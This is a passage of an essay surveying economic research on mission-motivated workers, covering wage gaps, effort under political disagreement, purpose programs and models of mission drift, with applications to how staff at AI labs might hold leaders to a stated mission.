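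For example, suppose a company that allows publishing offers a top scientist $100,000 and a less accomplished one $72,000, while a company that doesn't allow it offers them $110,000 and $80,000. If the top scientist takes the job with publishing and the other takes the one without, the company that allows publishing pays $20,000 more. It looks as if scientists are paid extra to publish, although each was offered less for the job that allowed it.

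Later work found that scientists vary a great deal in how much they care about publishing. Sauermann and Roach, in *The Price of Silence*, asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept from companies that differed only in their publishing policies. Many required a large premium to give up publishing, but a significant share cared little about it, and some seemed to see it as a burden. *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (Sauermann and Roach, 2014) covered a larger sample of more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates. Some would not give up publishing at almost any price, but more than a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would have given it up for no extra pay.

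This fits the earlier paper *A taste for science?* (Roach and Sauermann, 2010), which found that PhD students who prefer industry care less about academic science and more about salary than those who prefer universities. So a company can avoid paying much for secrecy by hiring people who don't mind it. But the scientists who consider themselves most able, and those from top institutions, demand the most to give up publishing, and they are expensive even at a company that allows it. For example, a company might have to pay such a scientist $120,000 if it allows publishing and $140,000 if it doesn't, while a less able candidate would take $100,000 either way.

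These surveys record what people say they would accept, while Stern's data came from actual offers. But the surveys also show why people want to publish, which offers can't. Some want to contribute to science, and others want to build a reputation that will get them a better job. Sauermann and Roach suggest that those who publish for their careers may accept lower pay now but demand more later, or leave. If an AI lab hired a researcher of this kind, a comparison of salaries would make them look motivated by the lab's mission even if they didn't care about it.

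If an AI lab that used to publish its research becomes secretive, it can replace the researchers who object with people who never cared about publishing, though they may be less able.

### Telling applicants about the employer's purpose

Experiments avoid many of these problems because the researcher can offer the same job with and without a social purpose. In *Social responsibility messages and worker wage requirements*, Burbano (2016) recruited people for short jobs on two online marketplaces and told only some of them about the employer's social responsibility. One employer was a fictitious company on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for small payments, and the other was a real start-up on Elance, a site for freelancers.

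On Mechanical Turk, the message only slightly reduced the pay people wanted on average. It had a clearer effect on the best performers, who gave up the extra pay they would otherwise have demanded. On Elance, Burbano found that people who had read the message bid 44% less for the same job.

For *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, Hedblom, Hickman and List set up a real company, HHL Solutions, which hired people to record information from Google Street View pictures. The experiment involved more than 1,100 job seekers. Advertising the work as socially oriented increased applications by 25%, about as much as raising the wage 36% would have. It also attracted people who were more productive and did better work.

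The 36% figure measures the message's effect on the number of applicants, not how much less people would have worked for. It is high partly because pay had a fairly weak effect on applications. On these figures, raising the wage by 10% would have brought in only about 7% more applicants. Hedblom and colleagues also found that higher pay and the social message each made the other more effective.

These effects are much bigger than the 1% loss among Florida workers, for several possible reasons. A person can afford to give up half the pay for an afternoon's work more easily than 10% of a salary for years. Someone deciding whether to work for an unknown company online may also take its good deeds as a sign that it will treat workers fairly and pay them on time. Freelancers who badly want a particular job may bid low to win it. The experiments are still useful, but it would be a mistake to apply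 the 44% to a career.

### Lower pay at greener employers

Krueger, Metzger and Wu (2026), in *The Sustainability Wage Gap*, combined records of the whole Swedish private-sector workforce from 2001 to 2017 with an online survey in which 300 people rated how environmentally sustainable different industries were. They counted the top fifth of 95 industries as sustainable. Their main analysis covers men, because Sweden's military enlistment tests provide detailed measures of men's cognitive and other skills.

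Men in sustainable industries earned about 8% less than men with similar skills and backgrounds who did the same job elsewhere. In occupations that exist in nearly every industry, the gap was about 13%. It was about 5% among people who had worked in both kinds of industry and about 10% among those who had worked in only one kind, whom a study of movers leaves out. Following the same workers over time also gave an estimate of about 5%, which suggests that hidden differences in ability explain little of the gap. The sustainable industries attracted workers with more education and higher test scores.

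Krueger and colleagues tested the most likely alternative explanations. People in sustainable industries didn't work shorter hours. Their pay didn't grow fast enough to make up for the low starting point, and a meaningful gap remained after ten years in the job. The industry comparison is imperfect, because polluting industries might be more profitable or have stronger unions. But within the same industry, workers at firms with the best environmental ratings still earned about 4% less. Krueger and colleagues also cite experiments from 2025 and 2026, including ones in Brazil and Switzerland, in which people gave up pay to work for more meaningful or responsible employers.

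They also found that firms paid higher wages in years when they received bad publicity about their environmental, social or governance record. This result bears directly on what happens when leaders damage a mission, and it is consistent with Besley and Ghatak's model. But the publicity covered labor disputes as well as pollution, so some firms may have raised pay to settle a complaint about pay. The publicity also damaged firms' reputations with outsiders, so they may have had to pay more to attract recruits rather than to appease existing staff.

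### Why pay is a poor measure of motivation

Nonprofit employees may earn less because their work is easier. Johnston and Johnston had no data on hours or benefits, and they suggest that a more relaxed working environment may be one reason so many people move to nonprofits. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures for 2018 to 2022, nonprofit employees worked an average of 37.3 hours a week and for-profit employees 38.6. That difference of about 3% could explain a 1% loss of earnings without any sacrifice for a mission. In Ruhm and Borkoski's data, accounting for hours cut the original 11% gap roughly in half.

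Finding no pay gap can be just as misleading. The Bureau points out that a gap appears only if the last person an employer needs to hire is willing to take less. Suppose a for-profit hospital pays nurses $80,000, and 60 nurses in town would work at a nonprofit one for $72,000. A nonprofit that needs 50 nurses can pay $72,000, but one that needs 100 has to pay $80,000 to fill its remaining jobs. If it pays everyone the same, there is no gap, even though 60 of its 100 nurses would have worked for $72,000.

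The gap also depends on how hard employers compete, as in Besley and Ghatak's model. In Florida, moving to a nonprofit cut a worker's pay by 6.5% in 2005 but had no effect on it by 2008. From 2009 to 2012, nonprofits paid 2% to 3% more than firms. People's interest in good causes probably did not change that quickly. Johnston and Johnston think nonprofits may have used their savings to maintain pay through the recession, while firms cut it.

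Competition between employers with the same mission can remove the pay gap. Suppose a researcher is worth $400,000 to any employer and values a certain mission at $60,000. If only one lab has that mission, it can hire the researcher for $340,000, which is 15% less than an ordinary technology company would pay. If the researcher becomes worth $800,000 to every employer, the lab must pay $740,000. The sacrifice is still $60,000, but it is 7.5% of the outside offer, and a salary of $740,000 doesn't look like a sacrifice. If a second lab with the same mission also bids, the two will push the salary up to $800,000. The researcher then gives up no pay but is as motivated as before. Besley and Ghatak's model leaves out this bidding because it assumes each mission has as many workers as employers.

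A better test at an AI lab would compare offers made to the same person, as Stern did, but before and after the lab breaks a commitment. If the researcher in the example was earning $340,000 and now won't stay for less than $370,000, the decision has halved the mission's value to them, and the lab must pay $30,000 more to keep them. If they stay at $340,000, they may not mind the decision, or they may object to it but stay because they care about the outcome.

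## Evidence on effort and disagreement, from the 2010s to 2025

People hold back when they oppose their employer's mission. In one experiment, students stuffing envelopes for a presidential campaign they opposed did 43% less than students who cared little either way, while students who supported the campaign did 23% more. The effect seems to be much smaller in ordinary jobs. Cost overruns on American government contracts are larger by about 1% of the contract's value when the official in charge and the president belong to different parties, and few officials leave over the disagreement.

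### An experiment with campaign letters

It is hard to measure how much a shared mission adds to effort, because people choose jobs whose mission they like, and those people may be harder workers anyway. Carpenter and Gong (2016), in *Motivating Agents*, avoided this problem by deciding at random who worked for whom. They ran their experiment during the 2012 US presidential race between Barack Obama and Mitt Romney, whose campaigns had well-known aims and, unlike a cancer charity, many opponents.

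Their 2013 working paper reports that the 207 participants, all college students, first answered a web survey about their politics. About two weeks later, in a laboratory, they spent 15 minutes addressing and stuffing letters for their college without pay, which showed how fast each could work. They then had another 15 minutes to do the same for one of the two campaigns, writing to independent voters in a contested county in Ohio. Everyone received $20 for this round, and about half also received a bonus of 50 cents or $1 for each finished letter.

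Students working for their own side finished 15.6 letters on average, 72% more than the 9.1 finished by those working for the other side. Most of the gap came from students who didn't finish any letters, who made up 35 of the 103 mismatched students and one of the 104 matched students. The mismatched students who did work averaged 13.7 letters.

A gap like this could mean that supporters try harder or that opponents hold back. The survey asked students how they would divide $100 between themselves and a campaign, and Carpenter and Gong used those who would give nothing as a rough stand-in for workers with no mission. These students averaged 12.8 letters. Students who would give something averaged 15.8 letters for their own side and 7.3 for the other, so opposition reduced output by nearly twice as much as support raised it. This comparison is less reliable than the main one because researchers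 cannot randomly assign students to care about politics.

The amount a student would give also served as a measure of commitment. It made no difference to output among students working for their own side, but among those working for the other side, each extra $10 was associated with about half a letter less. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes that committed staff will restrain their leaders.

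Effort also depended on how far a student's politics were from the candidate's on a seven-point scale from strong Democrat to strong Republican. Students one step away worked about as hard as those who matched exactly. Those three steps away finished 5.6 fewer letters, and those four steps away 6.9 fewer. If staff react to a change of mission in the same way, a small change will barely reduce their effort, but a large one will reduce it a lot. A leader who made a large change in small steps would still end up with reluctant staff, unless their views changed too. The experiment can't show whether their views would change, because it compared different people at one point in time.

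Other experiments have generally found smaller gains from a match, and Carpenter and Gong think this is partly because those experiments didn't include opponents. *Incentives for Motivated Agents* (Gerhards, 2013) reports an online experiment in which employees of a humanitarian nonprofit chose how much effort to make. They chose more when the project matched their mission, whatever the piece rate. Carpenter and Gong put the gain at 32%. They also describe a 2012 experiment by Fehrler and Kosfeld, in which people motivated by a mission worked significantly harder only if employers could screen them by offering less attractive pay.

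Workers may also care what their employer believes. The experiment in *What drives motivated agents* separated the appeal of working for a preferred mission from the appeal of an employer who shares it, and found that the second mattered more. If so, a leader who visibly stopped believing in the official mission could lose some of the staff's effort even if the mission and the project stayed the same.

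### How much effort a bonus can buy back

The bonus had a much bigger effect on the mismatched students:

| Students | Letters on fixed pay | Letters with a bonus | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 14.7 | 16.6 | 13% |
| Mismatched | 6.3 | 11.8 | 86% |

Output was about the same whether the bonus was 50 cents or $1. At 50 cents, each extra letter cost about $1.10 in bonuses for mismatched students and about $4.30 for matched students, because most of the matched students' bonuses paid for letters they would have finished anyway. An employer with matched staff therefore has good reason to use weak bonuses, as Besley and Ghatak predicted.

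Carpenter and Gong's formula fits the details less well. It predicts that the bonus should add the same number of letters for both groups, but it added 5.4 for mismatched students and only 1.9 for matched ones. They explain this by assuming that the pleasure of helping one's own side fades with each additional letter. A simpler explanation may be that the matched students were already working nearly as fast as they could on fixed pay, since they had finished 13.9 letters in the unpaid round for their college.

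If a leader with matched staff on fixed pay switched to the opposite mission and kept the same people, these figures imply that output would fall from 14.7 letters to 6.3. The leader would gain only if each letter for the new mission were worth 2.3 times as much as one for the old. That would strongly discourage leaders from switching, but the students had little reason not to refuse, since they kept the $20 either way and had no job or career to lose.

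The bonus also weakened the resistance, recovering about two-thirds of the output lost to a mismatch. This is consistent with Landier and colleagues' model, in which a large bonus can free a leader from worrying about what staff prefer. It does not test Van den Steen's prediction that bonuses encourage disobedience, because the bonus in his model depends on the success of a plan the worker thinks will fail, whereas the students earned theirs for every letter, whoever won the election.

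Carpenter and Gong point out that a well-funded employer can use a mission to take advantage of its workers' goodwill. They cite a 2012 New York Times article about Apple store staff, who earned about $25,000 a year although many had skills that should have earned them much more. One former employee said that working for Apple felt like working for a "greater good". They also cite research by Gregg and colleagues, who found in 2011 that nonprofit workers were 12% more likely to agree to unpaid overtime. So some people seem to accept worse terms for a mission they believe in, but this evidence doesn't show whether they would keep accepting them after the employer had damaged the mission.

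### Officials under a president of the other party

A change of president alters the mission of the US government overnight but leaves most of its staff in place. Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023), in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, used this to study disagreement in real jobs. They linked the personnel records of federal employees from 1997 to 2019 to voter registration data and identified the party affiliation of almost two million people. (Fifteen states don't record party, so for those states they relied on a data company's predictions.)

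To measure performance, Spenkuch and colleagues focused on procurement officers, who help choose the government's suppliers and then oversee the contracts. The contract records include the officer's email address, which let them match nearly 1.1 million contracts for services and building works, signed between 2004 and 2019, to 15,187 officers. They left out defense contracts, for which the personnel data don't identify people.

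They then compared each officer's results under different presidents. When Obama replaced George W. Bush in 2009, Democratic officers gained a president of their own party and Republican officers lost one. A general rise in costs that year would have affected both groups, so only a difference between their changes counts as an effect of politics. The groups swapped places again when Donald Trump took office in 2017.

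The average contract cost 18.6% more than planned. When the officer and the president belonged to the same party, the overrun was 1.1 percentage points smaller. The difference was 1.8 points for contracts of at least $25,000, and there was no clear difference for smaller ones. Contracts planned to last about five months or more also finished slightly closer to schedule when the two shared a party. The effect on costs was similar for Democrats and Republicans, and the two groups' overruns had not been moving apart before the presidency changed hands.

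Spenkuch and colleagues found little support for alternative explanations. Officers did not get fewer or easier contracts when their party was in power, and good results did not help their careers more. The most likely explanation is lower morale among officers whose party was out of power. In a large government survey, employees who were likely to be Democrats reported more effort and a stronger sense of their agency's mission under Democratic presidents. The survey was anonymous, so the researchers estimated each person's politics from sex, minority status and department. These employees also reported more trust and better feedback from their supervisors under Democratic presidents, so some of the difference in effort may be a response to how their supervisors treated them.

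Very few officials seem to have left over politics. The share of Democrats in the career civil service barely changed from one president to the next, and overall departures did not rise noticeably when the presidency changed hands. Among senior career executives, however, exits rose significantly in the last quarter of Obama's presidency. Presidents had more influence over the small number of political appointees, whom they can dismiss at any time and who were 49 percentage points more likely to be Democrats under a Democratic president. Presidents had much less influence over the senior career service, where new recruits were 6% to 10% more likely than usual to be from the president's party.

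Spenkuch and colleagues suggest two reasons why officials stay. A long government career may be worth a few years under a president they object to, and some may hope to influence policy from inside. They cite a senior diplomat who left over Trump's decision to withdraw from the Paris climate agreement but encouraged colleagues to stay and keep making things a little better. In the models, people who care about outcomes also stay to influence policy, though a secure job is another good reason to stay.

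An extra 1% on the cost of contracts is a very weak restraint on leaders, because no president is likely to reconsider a policy over it. Leaders also can't respond to a loss they haven't noticed, and researchers needed more than a million contract records to detect this one.

But resistance is probably stronger among employees who have to carry out a disputed policy themselves than among procurement officers. A Democrat who buys cleaning services for a Republican administration may dislike its policies, but the cleaning has little to do with them. Spenkuch and colleagues mention press reports that some staff at the Environmental Protection Agency responded to the first Trump administration's rollback of environmental rules by refusing to comply, leaking confidential information or quitting. The students in the envelope experiment were also working directly for a cause they opposed, since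 every letter they finished might have helped the other side win.

The results may also not carry over to companies. Spenkuch and colleagues note that a private firm can more easily reassign employees who disagree, and that those employees may leave. People who apply for civil service jobs may expect to serve presidents they dislike, which would make disagreement less damaging there than in a company whose staff joined for a particular mission. The researchers consider it an open question whether disagreement does more damage in public or private organizations.

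### Work that is hard to monitor

Neither the envelope experiment nor the procurement study varied how closely anyone supervised the work, so neither tests directly whether committed staff need less monitoring. In the procurement study, though, political disagreement made more difference to large contracts, where the officer's judgment matters more, and seemed to make more difference to contracts with unpredictable costs. This fits Besley and Ghatak's model of badly measured results, in which effort depends more on motivation when the employer can't tell how well the work went. If the same is true at AI labs, a loss of motivation would do the most damage in open-ended research, where managers would also find it hardest to detect.

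A good cause may make monitoring more necessary. For *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, List and Momeni hired more than 1,500 workers and introduced some of them to the employer's socially responsible activities. This raised the number who shirked their main duties by 24%. List and Momeni think the likely cause is "moral licensing", in which people who feel they have done good in one way allow themselves to behave badly in another.

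Hedblom and colleagues found that advertising a job as socially oriented attracted more productive workers. This seems to conflict with the finding that a cause can give workers an excuse to cut corners, but both results could be right. A cause may attract better applicants and still have that effect on some of the people hired.

Moral licensing would be a serious problem at an AI lab if employees excused a harmful decision by reasoning that the lab does good overall. List and Momeni's experiment is only weak evidence that this would happen, because its workers cheated an employer to save themselves effort, which is quite different from helping a leader do something questionable. The experiment does suggest that a company can't assume its staff will behave well just because it has told them about a good cause.

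### Employees who examine their own purpose

Some employers encourage staff to reflect on their own values without trying to persuade them of a company mission. *Meaning at Work* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2025) evaluates one such program at a large consumer goods company. Employees spend two weeks on readings and exercises inspired by the psychiatrist Viktor Frankl, who believed that people's main motivation is the search for meaning. They then spend a day in small groups telling stories about their childhood, a difficult challenge, an interest outside work and a success. Each employee writes a one-sentence statement of purpose and considers whether their current job serves it. The company's head of human resources, who loved fireworks as a child, chose "to be a firework artist" and compared coordinating creative people to putting on a good display.

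The company couldn't offer the program to everyone at once, so Ashraf and colleagues chose at random which of nearly 3,000 office workers in 14 countries to invite. About 65% of those invited took part. Those who weren't invited had to wait until the study ended in December 2021.

About 13.2% of the uninvited employees left the company each year, and an invitation raised that rate by 2.8 percentage points. The gap opened within about three months and did not close later, so the program wasn't only hastening departures that would have happened anyway. The share of employees performing below the company's standard fell by 2.6 percentage points, from about 10%. Half of that fall came from weak performers leaving and half from those who stayed improving. The people who left seem to have been relatively well paid for work that meant little to them.

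The researchers explain the departures by assuming that the program helps people see the meaning in any job, including jobs elsewhere. Suppose an employee could move to a more meaningful job that pays $2,000 less. If she has never thought much about meaning at work, she might value the extra meaning at only $1,000 and stay. If the program raises that figure to $3,000, she leaves.

In their model, the meaning of a job also makes effort less tiresome. For a worker of average ability, effort is

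e = b(1 + λm),

where b is the share of output that the worker receives as a bonus, m is how meaningful the job is to that person and λ is how clearly the person sees the meaning. Meaning multiplies the effect of the bonus here, while in Besley and Ghatak's formula motivation is simply added to it. The envelope experiment fits neither version, since the bonus did least for the students who had the most motivation. The program at the consumer goods company can't settle the matter, because the researchers did not vary the bonuses.

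Among the roughly 44% who answered the survey, employees who had received an invitation felt that their goals overlapped more with the company's. Asking people to examine their values can therefore make a company's workforce more committed, partly because the people who fit least well leave. That is good for an ordinary company's performance. But at an AI lab, those who left might include people who thought the lab was abandoning its mission, and leaders would then face less disagreement from those who stayed. The study contains no evidence that the people who left this company objected to its decisions.

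The company could easily have misread the program's effects. It had been running the program for two years before the experiment, and the employees who chose to attend were more often top performers, who tended to stay. Attendance was therefore correlated with staying, even though the program made people more likely to leave. Similarly, even if the most committed employees at AI labs have the lowest turnover, their commitment may not be the reason they stay.

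Invited employees also gave higher priority to helping others and being useful to society, and lower priority to work-life balance and job security. An unscrupulous employer might exploit people who had stopped asking for those protections. This company promised not to use the program to cut pay or bonuses, and average bonuses rose. In Chicago Booth Review's *Purpose at Work Translates into Performance* (2026), Virginia Minni, one of the researchers, warns that such programs "can go the opposite way if employees start feeling like manipulated widgets." Telling staff a new story about their work may likewise lose its effect if they suspect leaders are using it to manage them.

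### Whether leaders take notice

None of these studies shows staff changing a leader's decision. The candidates had settled their platforms before the students arrived, and the procurement officers had no say in the president's agenda. At the consumer goods company, employees made decisions about their own jobs. The studies therefore measure what people do once a leader has chosen. They would not detect the kind of restraint in Besley and Ghatak's model, where the leader foresees the loss of effort and drops the plan, so nobody works less.

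For this to happen, leaders have to realize how much effort depends on the mission, and Gerhards's experiment gives some reason to doubt that they do. According to Carpenter and Gong, participants playing employers failed to see that they could offer smaller financial incentives to workers who already cared about the mission. Employers who overlook the effort they gain from a good match may also overlook the effort they would lose by abandoning the mission. They would then go ahead, and staff would work less without having restrained them. Experienced leaders may judge this better than participants in a short experiment, especially if they have seen morale collapse.

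A direct test would need leaders facing a real choice, staff whose views differed by chance, and a record of the options the leaders rejected. The research on executives who joined before their chief executive comes closer than the studies of effort, but it infers restraint from profits and acquisitions rather than observing the decisions themselves.

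## 2017 to 2026: models of a mission under commercial pressure

A company with both a mission and products to sell will sometimes have to choose between them. The profitable choice isn't always a betrayal of the mission, so it is hard for outsiders to judge whether the company's leaders have kept their word. Since 2017, economists have modeled who should make such choices, and when an owner who cares only about profit would keep a mission. In these models, committed staff can make a mission pay for itself, which gives owners a reason to protect it and to make more of their staff committed.

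### Why a manager's choice can be hard to judge

*Profit with purpose* (Besley and Ghatak, 2017) studies social enterprises, businesses that try to balance profit with a social purpose. The main difficulty is what Ghatak calls the mission-integrity problem. A manager chooses between a commercial action and a social one, and the social action is only sometimes worth its cost. Everyone can see which action the manager chose, but only the manager knows whether it was the right one.

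Suppose a clinic earns 10 if it charges a patient the full price and 4 if it gives a discount. The discount does good worth 9 if the patient is poor, but only 3 if the patient could have paid.

| Manager's choice | Profit plus social good, poor patient | Profit plus social good, patient who could pay |
|---|---|---|
| Full price | 10 + 0 = 10 | 10 + 0 = 10 |
| Discount | 4 + 9 = 13 | 4 + 3 = 7 |

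The manager should give the discount only to poor patients. But a manager who cares only about profit will always charge the full price and can claim that every patient could afford it. One who cares only about patients will always give the discount and can claim that they were all poor.

A nonprofit can avoid the problem by always giving the discount, and an ordinary firm can avoid it by always charging the full price. If half the patients are poor, either organization produces an average of 10 per patient. A social enterprise would produce 11.5 if its manager always chose correctly, but the freedom to choose also gives a bad manager an excuse.

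### What the choice of manager can fix

Besley and Ghatak's solution is to select managers who care about the mission. In the example, the discount costs 6 in profit. A manager who values each unit of social good at v units of profit will give the discount to a poor patient if 9v is more than 6, and to a patient who could pay if 3v is more than 6. A manager whose v is between 2/3 and 2 therefore gives it only to poor patients, which is the right choice. A manager with a lower v never gives the discount, like an ordinary firm, and one with a higher v always gives it, like a nonprofit.

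So the best manager of a social enterprise is not the one who cares most about the mission. Ghatak thinks deeply committed managers can do well in either a nonprofit or a social enterprise, and that the social enterprise, which is more flexible, may suit those whose commitment is strong but not absolute. He finds it ironic that the ban on distributing profits is essential only if managers are self-interested.

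Giving a manager a larger share of the profit can undo the benefit of choosing one who values social good. Suppose a manager receives 10% of the profit and values each unit of social good at 0.1. The manager then weighs profit and social good equally and chooses correctly. If the manager's share rises to 20%, the manager gives social good half as much weight as profit and always charges the full price. A lab that picks leaders for their values and then gives them large equity stakes could have the same problem.

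Commercial pressure can have this effect too. Suppose the full price rises, so that it earns 12 instead of 10. The discount is still right for poor patients, because 13 is more than 12, but it now costs 8 in profit. A manager with a v of 0.8, who used to choose correctly, now never gives the discount, even though the manager's values haven't changed. This is an example of mission drift, a gradual move away from the original mission, usually under financial pressure.

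If the full price earned 14, charging it would be right for everyone. An outsider who sees a clinic stop giving discounts can't tell whether it has drifted from its mission or responded sensibly to changed costs and benefits. Outsiders face the same problem when an AI lab releases a model sooner than it once promised, because its leaders can say that circumstances have changed.

Formal rules don't always prevent mission drift. Ghatak cites research showing that nonprofit hospitals in California shifted toward more profitable patients after a reform of Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. But he also cites evidence that nonprofit nursing homes provide better care in ways that are hard to measure.

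Companies can also appoint outsiders who sympathize with the mission to oversee the balance between mission and profit, as Anthropic does with a trust that elects some of its directors. Such overseers still depend on what managers tell them. Staff may be better placed to judge, because those who test a product may know as much about its risks as the person who decides to release it. The model leaves staff out because it assumes that only the manager knows the situation.

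### When committed staff make a mission pay

Even an owner with no interest in a mission may keep it if enough of the staff care about it. *Organizational Purpose and the Dynamics of Motivation* (Besley, Ghatak and Linchuan Xu, 2025) outlines a model of this, and *The Evolution of Motivation* (Besley and Ghatak, 2023) sets out a very similar model in full.

In both models, a share μ of the staff are motivated and the rest care only about money. Each year, the owner decides whether to pay for a mission, such as a greener but more expensive technology. The owner can't tell the two types of worker apart, so he offers everyone the same bonus, b.

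Suppose each worker either works hard and succeeds or does nothing, and the cost of hard work is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A worker who cares only about money then works hard with probability b. A motivated one does so with probability b + θ, as long as the firm keeps its mission. If success is worth π and the mission costs m per worker, the owner's profit per worker is

(π − b)(b + μθ) − m.

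The best bonus is (π − μθ)/2, which gives a profit of (π + μθ)²/4 − m. This is the 2005 formula with two changes. The owner benefits from the average motivation of the staff, μθ, and has to pay for the mission. Without the mission, profit is about π²/4, so in any one year the mission pays for itself if

μ > (√(π² + 4m) − π)/θ.

The threshold is about 49% when the mission costs 0.05 and π and θ are 0.6 and 0.3, as for the matched worker in the 2005 model.

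| Motivated share μ | Bonus b with the mission | Profit with the mission | Profit without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | 0.040 | 0.090 |
| 25% | 0.26 | 0.064 | 0.090 |
| 50% | 0.23 | 0.091 | 0.090 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 0.120 | 0.090 |
| 100% | 0.15 | 0.153 | 0.090 |

Above the threshold, staff restrain the owner without protesting or even intending to. Besley and Ghatak describe this as "soft power over the firm's objective". Keeping the mission is then more profitable than dropping it, though an outsider might think the owner was sacrificing profit for it.

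Competition makes the mission harder to keep. If it reduces the value of success from 0.6 to 0.4, the threshold rises from 49% to 67%, because extra effort is worth less to the owner. A more valuable market makes the mission easier to keep if the mission's cost stays the same. For example, if success is worth 0.8, the threshold falls to 39%. But if the mission's cost also rises, from 0.05 to 0.09, the threshold goes back up to 67%. At AI labs, delaying a release probably costs more as the market grows, so higher revenue won't necessarily make a cautious mission easier to afford.

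### How a workforce gains or loses its motivation

In this model, motivation spreads from one worker to another, whereas the 2005 model treated each worker's motivation as fixed. A fraction ρ of the staff leave each year, and their replacements arrive caring only about money. In the 2023 version, each newcomer gets a randomly chosen colleague as a mentor. While the firm keeps its mission, motivated workers work hard more often than the others and earn more in bonuses, so newcomers are more likely to copy them. If the firm drops the mission, motivated workers lose some of their enthusiasm and earn less than the others, so newcomers are less likely to copy them.

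Let G be the chance that a newcomer with a motivated mentor directly adopts the mentor's attitude. Newcomers can also pick up motivation from the rest of the staff. Putting the two together, next year's motivated share is

μ + ρμ(1 − μ)(2G − 1).

The motivated share of staff grows if G is above one half and shrinks if it is below. Suppose 60% of staff are motivated at the start, 20% of staff leave each year, and G is 0.75 if the firm keeps its mission and 0.25 if it doesn't. After a year, the motivated share is 62.4% with the mission and 57.6% without it. In the long run, the share goes to either 100% or zero.

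A temporary lapse can therefore become permanent. Suppose a rival's new product raises the cost of the mission from 0.05 to 0.08 for a few years. With 60% of staff motivated, the owner earns 0.072 with the mission and 0.09 without it, and so drops it. If the cost returns to normal after four years, just over 50% of staff are still motivated and the owner brings the mission back. If it returns to normal after five years, the share has fallen to 48%, which is below the threshold, and the owner never brings the mission back. Economists call a lasting effect of a temporary change hysteresis.

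Higher turnover makes a lapse in the mission more dangerous. If 40% of the staff leave each year instead of 20%, three years without the mission are enough to lose it for good. Turnover also speeds up the growth of motivation while the firm keeps its mission, as long as newcomers still learn from existing staff. That may not hold at a lab that doubles in size in a year, where many newcomers would learn mainly from one another.

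An impatient owner may give up a mission that would have paid off eventually. If only 40% of the staff are motivated, keeping the mission loses money for four years while motivation builds up, and the owner doesn't recover these losses until the ninth year. Ghatak notes that a regulation that commits an impatient firm to a social objective could even raise its long-run profit.

A founder who believes in the mission can have the same effect as a regulation by keeping the mission through the early years when it is unprofitable. A new owner who wants only profit will keep the mission if the founder leaves after the motivated share has passed the threshold, but will drop it if the founder leaves before then.

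Besley and Ghatak cite the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's, whose ethical stance appeared in 2023 to have survived its takeover by Unilever. But the takeover agreement had given an independent board responsibility for the social mission, so profit may not explain why the stance survived. In 2025 co-founder Jerry Greenfield resigned and said the company had lost its independence.

Recruits who already care about the mission can keep motivation from dying out. If 10% of newcomers arrive motivated and stay that way, the motivated share in the example falls toward 22% instead of zero during a lapse. If 20% do, it never falls below 50%, and the owner will restore the mission once its cost returns to normal. AI labs can recruit from the many people who already worry about the effects of AI, which should make their missions more durable. But this protection could fail during a lapse, because such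 people may not want to join a lab that has dropped its mission.

### Owners who only pretend to care

In these models, staff can see whether the firm has kept its mission. In *Organizational Higher Purpose, Employee Effort, and Firm Financial Performance*, Thakor (2025) examined what happens when staff can't tell whether the owner cares about the mission. All employees in this model care about it, but some owners want only profit.

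An employee puts effort into finding a good project, and the owner then decides whether to fund it. Both kinds of owner fund very profitable projects. Only caring owners fund less profitable ones that serve the purpose at a financial loss. The employee gets a bonus, and the satisfaction of serving the purpose, only if the owner funds the project and it succeeds. Effort is therefore proportional to

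(b + θ)(h + fn),

where h is the chance that a good project is very profitable, n is the chance that it is one only a caring owner would fund, and f is the chance that the owner cares.

Suppose h and n are both 0.4, and half of all owners care. If employees can't tell owners apart, the second bracket is 0.6 at every firm. If they can, it is 0.8 at firms with caring owners and 0.4 at the rest. For the same bonus, an owner who wants only profit therefore gets 50% more effort by hiding that fact, while a caring owner gets 25% less than if employees knew the owner cared.

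When owners' motives are hidden, those who want only profit always earn more than those who also care about a purpose, because they get the same effort for the same pay and avoid projects that lose money. Owners who care can earn more when their motives are visible and employees value the purpose enough. Thakor offers this as a reason why studies disagree about whether purpose is good for profits. The model also implies that owners who don't care will spend money to look as if they do, and will spend more than the damage to their reputation alone would justify.

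Committed staff therefore protect a mission only as far as they can tell whether leaders are serving it. Thakor expects firms to develop reputations over time, but leaders who can blame circumstances may lose a good reputation slowly. Suppose the clinic's staff think their manager is equally likely to be one who always chooses correctly or one who wants only profit, and they can't tell which patients are poor. A good manager would charge half the patients the full price, so after one full-price patient the staff should still see a 33% chance that the manager is good. After three in a row, the chance is 11%. A lab makes far fewer decisions of this importance than a clinic does, so its staff may take years to learn as much about their leaders.

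### Purpose as an investment

If committed staff are profitable, owners have a reason to build commitment. Cabrales and Hauk (2026), in *Optimally designing purpose and meaning at work*, modeled firms that do this only as far as it raises profit. All workers in the model value meaning. Firms produce it by spending on what they call purpose, such as paid time for volunteering or for employees' own projects. This spending makes employees' contact with one another more meaningful, which makes the employees more productive. Some of this meaning lasts into the following year.

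If all workers are equally able, the firm's spending on purpose in the long run is proportional to

(1 − α)(α + v)/(1 − δλ),

where α is the workers' share of output, v is how much they enjoy a unit of meaning for its own sake, δ is the firm's patience and λ is the fraction of meaning that survives from one year to the next.

Cabrales and Hauk suggest that meaning fades faster where staff turnover is high. With δ at 0.95, a firm that keeps 90% of its meaning each year spends 3.6 times as much on purpose as one that keeps 50%. Higher turnover therefore makes investing in purpose less worthwhile, whereas in the model of motivated and unmotivated workers it only changed how quickly motivation spread or faded. They point out that retail and hospitality, which have high turnover, have traditionally relied more on pay and flexible schedules than on purpose, though this is only loose evidence for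 the model.

A worker-owned firm would invest more in purpose than an ordinary one. If workers keep 40% of output and v is 0.2, an ordinary firm invests only 30% as much as a worker-owned one. It receives 60% of any extra output, and its workers put half as much into their relationships with colleagues as worker-owners do, because they receive only 40%. If workers keep 70% of output, the ordinary firm invests a quarter less than it does when they keep 40%, because less of the gain goes to its owners. AI labs that pay their staff a large share of what they produce may likewise have less to gain from spending on purpose.

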